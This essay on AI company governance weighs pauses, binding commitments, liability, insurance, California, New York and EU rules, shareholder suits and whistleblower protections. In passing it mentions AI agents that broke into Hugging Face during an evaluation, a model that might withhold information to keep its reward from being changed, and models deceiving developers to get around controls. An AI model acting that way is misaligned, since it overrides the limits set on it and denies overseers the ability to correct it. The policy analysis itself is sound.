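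Keeping a model inside the company would not solve the problem. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, an internal model isn't safe just because the public can't use it, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A company can also profit from a model without selling it, by using it for research or to build products. Keeping models internal would also weaken outside checks, because a committee whose clearest power is to delay releases can do much less if the most dangerous models never reach a release decision. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by requiring a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

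There is even disagreement about who assesses these dangers at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denies this, but the newspaper has not withdrawn the report. According to Constantin's account of the report, the company described the change as streamlining before an IPO.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders all report to Jain, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's original concern was that no single team had an overview of all these subjects any more.

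Specialists who work alongside the people building a model may notice problems sooner than a separate team would. But warnings had already failed to pass between teams before the Hugging Face break-in, and dividing the work further could make this more likely. A director could find out whether the arrangement is helping or hurting by asking who combines the separate assessments and when that person last raised an objection. Investors had only a newspaper report and a denial, so they could not be sure whether the team existed.

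### What restraint looks like from outside

A pause can result from good oversight, but also from public pressure, fear of lawsuits or a shortage of computers. It is stronger evidence of good oversight when the other explanations are unlikely.

Suppose half of all developers have good oversight. After a public scandal and a threat from a senator, 90% of the developers with good oversight pause, but so do 60% of the rest. A pause then raises the chance that a developer has good oversight only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose a model fails a test that no outsider knows about. If half of the developers with good oversight withhold the model and only 5% of the rest do, withholding it raises the chance from 50% to 91%.

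By this reasoning, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of good oversight than its August pause. The 91% overstates the strength of that evidence, because OpenAI made the decision while lawmakers and journalists were watching it closely. If that pressure would have led 25% of badly run companies to withhold the model too, the chance falls from 91% to 67%.

The cases that outsiders hear about are also a biased sample, because companies have good reason to announce a costly act of caution and hardly any reason to announce that they went ahead despite a doubt. Suppose a developer faces 100 conflicts between safety and speed in a year. It chooses safety in 20 and announces them all. It chooses speed in the other 80, and two of those leak to the press. Outsiders see 22 decisions, 91% of them cautious, although the company was cautious only 20% of the time. The 78 decisions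 they don't see would include any grader check that an engineer rushed the day before a run, if nothing went wrong afterwards.

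## Can binding commitments and legal liability replace inspection?

Binding commitments and legal liability can reduce the amount of inspection an AI company needs, but they can't replace it. The company faces no penalty for a broken promise or a careless decision until somebody notices. Liability also weakens when the harm is larger than the company can pay for, and those harms matter most to the public.

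Binding commitments and legal liability are attractive because they don't require constant monitoring. Drivers slow down on a road with a few speed cameras, even between the cameras, but they wouldn't if there were none.

### When a promise is worth something

A promise is a form of bonding, and a company that considers only money will keep it if:

gain from breaking it < chance that somebody notices × cost of being caught

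Suppose a developer promises to spend two weeks reviewing its graders before every large training run. Skipping the review once would gain it $200 million, and getting caught would cost it $1 billion in lost customers. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected cost is only $50 million and the promise is worth little. If the chance is 30%, the expected cost is $300 million and the developer does the review. A $6 billion penalty with a 5% chance of getting caught has the same expected cost, so a larger penalty can make up for some missing inspection.

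Most safety frameworks bind companies only weakly, because the company writes the promise, judges whether it has kept it, and can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) criticizes corporate promises in general for the same reason, since boards can proclaim their social responsibility without anyone being able to hold them to it.

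A developer could strengthen its promise by agreeing to give a year's notice before any weakening takes effect. It could also deposit money, say $2 billion, that it would forfeit if an outside evaluator found graders that nobody had reviewed. If the evaluator checked the sample of 60 graders described earlier, a developer that had skipped 5% of its reviews would lose about $1.9 billion on average, and one that had done them all would lose nothing. Offering the deposit would itself be evidence of care, but the arrangement depends on an evaluator who can see the graders.

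Customers can also ask for binding commitments. Sharma advises companies that buy AI to negotiate notice of any material change in the protections they were promised, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a right to end the contract. A bank that can cancel a large order has more influence than a small shareholder, but it still has to find out that the protections have changed.

### Gaps in contracts and gaps in training

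Investors can't instead rely on a contract that specifies exactly what managers must do, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday is incomplete, because it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

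*AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023) applied this theory to AI companies after OpenAI's board crisis. Since investors can't write a rule for every situation, corporate governance gives somebody the right to decide whatever the rules leave open. In a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Matteo Gatti explains that Tallarita thinks this safeguard may fail because the right to switch off an AI system is useless if the system has become uncontrollable. Tallarita therefore wants governments to apply legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation.

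The programmers who train a model have the same difficulty as the investors. In reinforcement learning, the reward functions as a contract, and it has gaps for similar reasons. The reasons in this table come from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, and most of the examples are hypothetical.

| Reason for the gap | In a manager's contract | In a model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | no clause on what to do if models start leaving each other messages | a boat-racing program earned more points by circling than by finishing the race |
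| Covering it would cost too much | the lawyers stop drafting | the engineers stop adding tests to the grader |
| Nobody can verify the result | "take reasonable care" | "be honest" |
| Everyone expects to know more later | the parties plan to renegotiate | the developer plans to retrain |

The comparison between a manager and an AI model is limited, because a manager arrives with his own aims, whereas a developer chooses what to train a model to do. In principle, then, the developer and the model share a goal, but in practice an imperfect reward can give the model a different one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system that expected its designers to change its reward might withhold information to prevent the change. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the related point that people can't be sure what an AI agent is optimising even when they know it is optimising something.

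People also fill gaps in their contracts with custom, law and common sense. A farmer selling peas knows they can't be rotten, even if the contract doesn't say so, and a court will agree with the buyer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way. But a court can't usefully fine a model as it can a farmer, so any penalty has to fall on the developer.

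One solution economists offer to an incomplete contract is to sell the whole project to the agent, who then keeps every gain, bears every loss and needs no instructions. This works only if the agent doesn't mind risk and is rich enough to cover the losses, and no AI company is rich enough to cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

### Harm larger than the company

Liability is the obvious remedy for an externality because it makes a company pay for the harm it does to other people. Tallarita thinks the best hope for private governance is to "strike an alliance with the profit motive", according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). Liability is one way to do that, because it makes accidents expensive for investors.

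The legal economist Steven Shavell described the main weakness of liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes will treat that harm as if it were no larger than the company's assets. For example, if a precaution cuts the probability of an accident by 0.1 percentage point, liability gives a company worth $1 trillion reason to spend at most $1 billion on it, even if the accident would cause far more than $1 trillion in harm.

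| Harm to others | Effect of the accident on the business itself | Investors' loss without liability | Investors' loss with liability | Value of the precaution to investors, with liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | none | 0 | $200 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $10,000 billion | none | 0 | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |
| $10,000 billion | ruin | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |

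In the first row, liability works perfectly, so investors count the whole harm. In the second, they count only a tenth of it, even though the precaution is worth $10 billion to the people at risk. In the third, liability adds nothing because the shares would be worthless even without it.

Shavell also showed that the legal rule matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it was careless. Suppose the company in the second row can cut the risk from 0.3% to 0.2% by delaying a release, and a court would consider the delay part of reasonable care. The delay lowers the company's expected payment from $3 billion to $2 billion under strict liability, and to zero under negligence. If the delay costs $2 billion, it is worthwhile for the company only under negligence.

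The court has to do much more under the negligence rule, though. Under strict liability, a judge has to establish the harm and what caused it. A judge applying the negligence rule also has to find out what precautions the company took and decide whether they were enough, years after an engineer rushed the check.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts address harms too large for any company to pay for by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the second row, the company couldn't pay $9,000 billion of the harm. If there were 100 such near misses for every catastrophe, a court could add $90 billion to the damages for each near miss, which the company could afford. But judges would have trouble estimating that ratio, and developers would have less reason to search their own records for near misses, as Anthropic did.

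### Insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance so that there is money to compensate victims. Insurance might also reduce accidents, because an insurer with its own money at risk has good reason to inspect the developer.

But Shavell showed that compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe it. Say a developer must insure against the $200 billion accident, which has a 0.2% chance of happening if the developer is careful and 0.3% if it isn't. An insurer that could tell the difference would charge about $400 million if the developer was careful and $600 million if it wasn't, so being careful would save the developer $200 million. An insurer that couldn't tell would charge every developer the same, perhaps $500 million, and being careful would save nothing. The developer would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance and had to pay for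 the accident itself.

Insurers seem more inclined to exclude AI risks than to inspect AI companies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that by April 2026 state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls this regulating "by withdrawal". Most of the affected policyholders are ordinary businesses that use AI rather than frontier developers, but the exclusions suggest that insurers don't think they can price the risk.

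Nuclear insurance is a possible model. American operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident at any plant they all contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care whether its competitors are careless, and competitors are among the few outsiders who could tell. But developers would have to let each other inspect their work, which trade secrets and competition law both make difficult. Even a pool 50 times as large as the nuclear one would cover only 8% of a $10 trillion harm.

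### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required step without waiting for a catastrophe, and the company can usually afford the fine. Three sets of rules aimed at frontier developers now allow such fines or soon will.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | since January 2026 | from 1 January 2027 | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
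| Main duties | publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, summarise risks from internal use | publish a safety framework and follow it | document models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours | without undue delay |
| Who receives the incident reports | the state's Office of Emergency Services | a new office in the state's financial regulator | the European Commission's AI Office |
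| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes safety frameworks more binding by requiring large developers to follow the ones they publish. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the company still writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by keeping its commitments vague.

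The fines in the two American laws are tiny for companies of this size. If skipping a step would gain a developer $100 million and the state has a 20% chance of finding out, only a fine above $500 million would deter it. The maximum European fine for a company with annual revenue of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, which would be enough. In California, publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

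Regulators also depend on how the law defines an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have qualified, since nobody was hurt and it began during an evaluation.

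The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. The toughest of these laws therefore includes inspection, but it applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included research models that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

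Federal law does not appear to have displaced the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order can't repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft from June would preempt state laws for three years. A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but it would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, although a federal standard may follow.

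Some campaigners are going to court instead of waiting for Congress. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written for Public Citizen and three other groups, seeks orders from a San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It argues that the companies' systems are already breaking the law without human direction and that the companies have no reliable way to control them.

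An injunction avoids Shavell's problem because it applies before the harm, so it doesn't matter whether the company could pay damages after a catastrophe. But if the plaintiffs are right that the developers don't understand their own systems, the judge will struggle to decide what the companies must do to make those systems safe, and someone with access will have to check whether they have done it.

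### What shareholders can demand

Shareholders can sue a company that misled them. If Anthropic's registration statement contained an important falsehood, people who bought shares in the IPO could recover their losses without proving that the company knew it was false. For later statements, they would generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless. In either case, damages depend on a fall in the share price. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at $83 and saw the price fall to $75 when the truth came out could claim $8,000. The company would pay, so much of the cost would fall on its other shareholders.

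Lawyers already bring many cases about AI, but few about its dangers. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) takes a Stanford count of 53 AI-related class actions up to the middle of 2025 and excludes at least seven that made no specific allegation about AI. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) examined nine rulings on companies' requests to dismiss such cases, and in all nine the judge dismissed at least part of the claim. The D&O Diary's *AI Infrastructure Company Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) describes a typical case, brought against the cloud company CoreWeave after a newspaper reported delays at its data centres. The suit alleges that CoreWeave misled investors about its business.

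As of early December 2026, no shareholder seems to have sued a frontier developer for securities fraud over its safety statements. The closest cases come from Oregon and Virginia, which sued SpaceX in November under consumer law. Oregon alleges that the company misrepresented the safety features of its Grok chatbot. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that SpaceX blames users who deliberately got around its safeguards. Investigators in these cases could see the images that Grok produced, but a rushed grader check leaves no comparable evidence.

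Anthropic would also be a difficult target. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's filing. But a warning that something might happen doesn't protect a company if it has already happened. Alphabet paid $350 million to settle a case in which shareholders said it had warned about privacy problems in general terms while concealing a known flaw in its Google+ social network.

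Fraud law makes a company's specific statements more believable, but it also discourages the company from making them, because silence is legally safer. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a pure omission, only over a statement that the omission makes misleading. A developer that says it "reviews every grader" therefore takes a legal risk if staff skip some, while one that never mentions graders usually doesn't.

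Delaware law also lets shareholders, even those with a single share, ask to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need a credible basis for suspecting the wrongdoing. In the Blue Bell ice cream case, people had already died when a shareholder used this right to get the board's minutes before suing. Since 2025 the law has mostly limited such requests to formal documents, including minutes and the papers that directors received. These could show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's board never discussed a danger, but not what an engineer did before a training run.

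Shareholders can also put questions to a vote. Under rules the US securities regulator adopted in 2020, an investor must have held $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. A person who first bought Anthropic shares in the IPO therefore can't qualify before November 2027. Most proposals are only advisory, and the controlling shareholders can vote them down.

A proposal or a public letter can still embarrass a company into publishing something. WIRED reports that several AI safety groups wrote to SpaceX asking it to disclose, among other things, whether xAI would keep developing frontier models. Outsiders can't verify such an answer, but they can notice if the company later contradicts it.

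### Protecting the people who can see

Engineers can already see what investors, judges and regulators can't, so laws that protect them when they report problems may do more than most of the measures above. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter. A warning could then reach the board without a manager having to pass it on.

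The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who builds graders may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the law. At listed companies, federal law also protects employees who report securities fraud, but skipping a safety check isn't fraud unless the company has misled investors about it. Since August 2026, the EU has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of its AI rules.

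These rights mostly help people after their careers have been damaged. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a former xAI engineer who says the company dismissed him for speaking up. Suppose an engineer is dismissed for reporting a problem and loses $2 million of unvested shares. If she has a 60% chance of winning that money back in court, she still loses $800,000 on average and spends several years in litigation.

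### Named decisions and an outsider who can stop them

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record each consequential decision before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it and what happened afterwards. A named person would be responsible. The public would see a summary, while the evidence and the challengers' names would go to an outside supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished.

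This proposal is the closest to the grader check. It covers decisions made long before a release, including which training environments staff removed and which incidents they treated as minor. It would also support several of the other devices, since a judge deciding whether a company was negligent needs a record of its precautions, and an insurer could use the same record to set a premium.

Liability gives companies a reason to keep poor records. A written note such as "we skipped the second week of review to meet the launch date" could cost a company billions in court, so its lawyers may advise staff to discuss such decisions by phone. The law could keep honest reports out of lawsuits, as some aviation reporting schemes do, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by what the person making it knew at the time. They admit that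 too much personal exposure makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

A decision also gets recorded only if somebody recognises it as consequential. An engineer who thinks of a rushed check as a scheduling question won't record it. The rule would need a simple trigger. For example, it could require an entry for every reinforcement learning run above a certain size, including the hours that staff spent on the graders.

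The second proposal is a supervisor inside each company who can halt specified actions, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a highly capable model or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. Today's embedded evaluators cannot halt such actions. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive. Developers would give up some control, unlike under Ball's proposed private certification, where they give up some secrecy in return for less liability.

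The authors would start with voluntary publication, then move to a contract and finally a law. The contract is the weak point. A company that faces a stop costing it years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business, and that the stops take effect only when enough developers have signed. (Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest that they disclose.)

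Banking shows that a supervisor may hesitate to use its legal powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor at an AI developer would have to make such decisions on weaker evidence, because nobody can yet measure a model's safety the way an examiner can measure a bank's capital.
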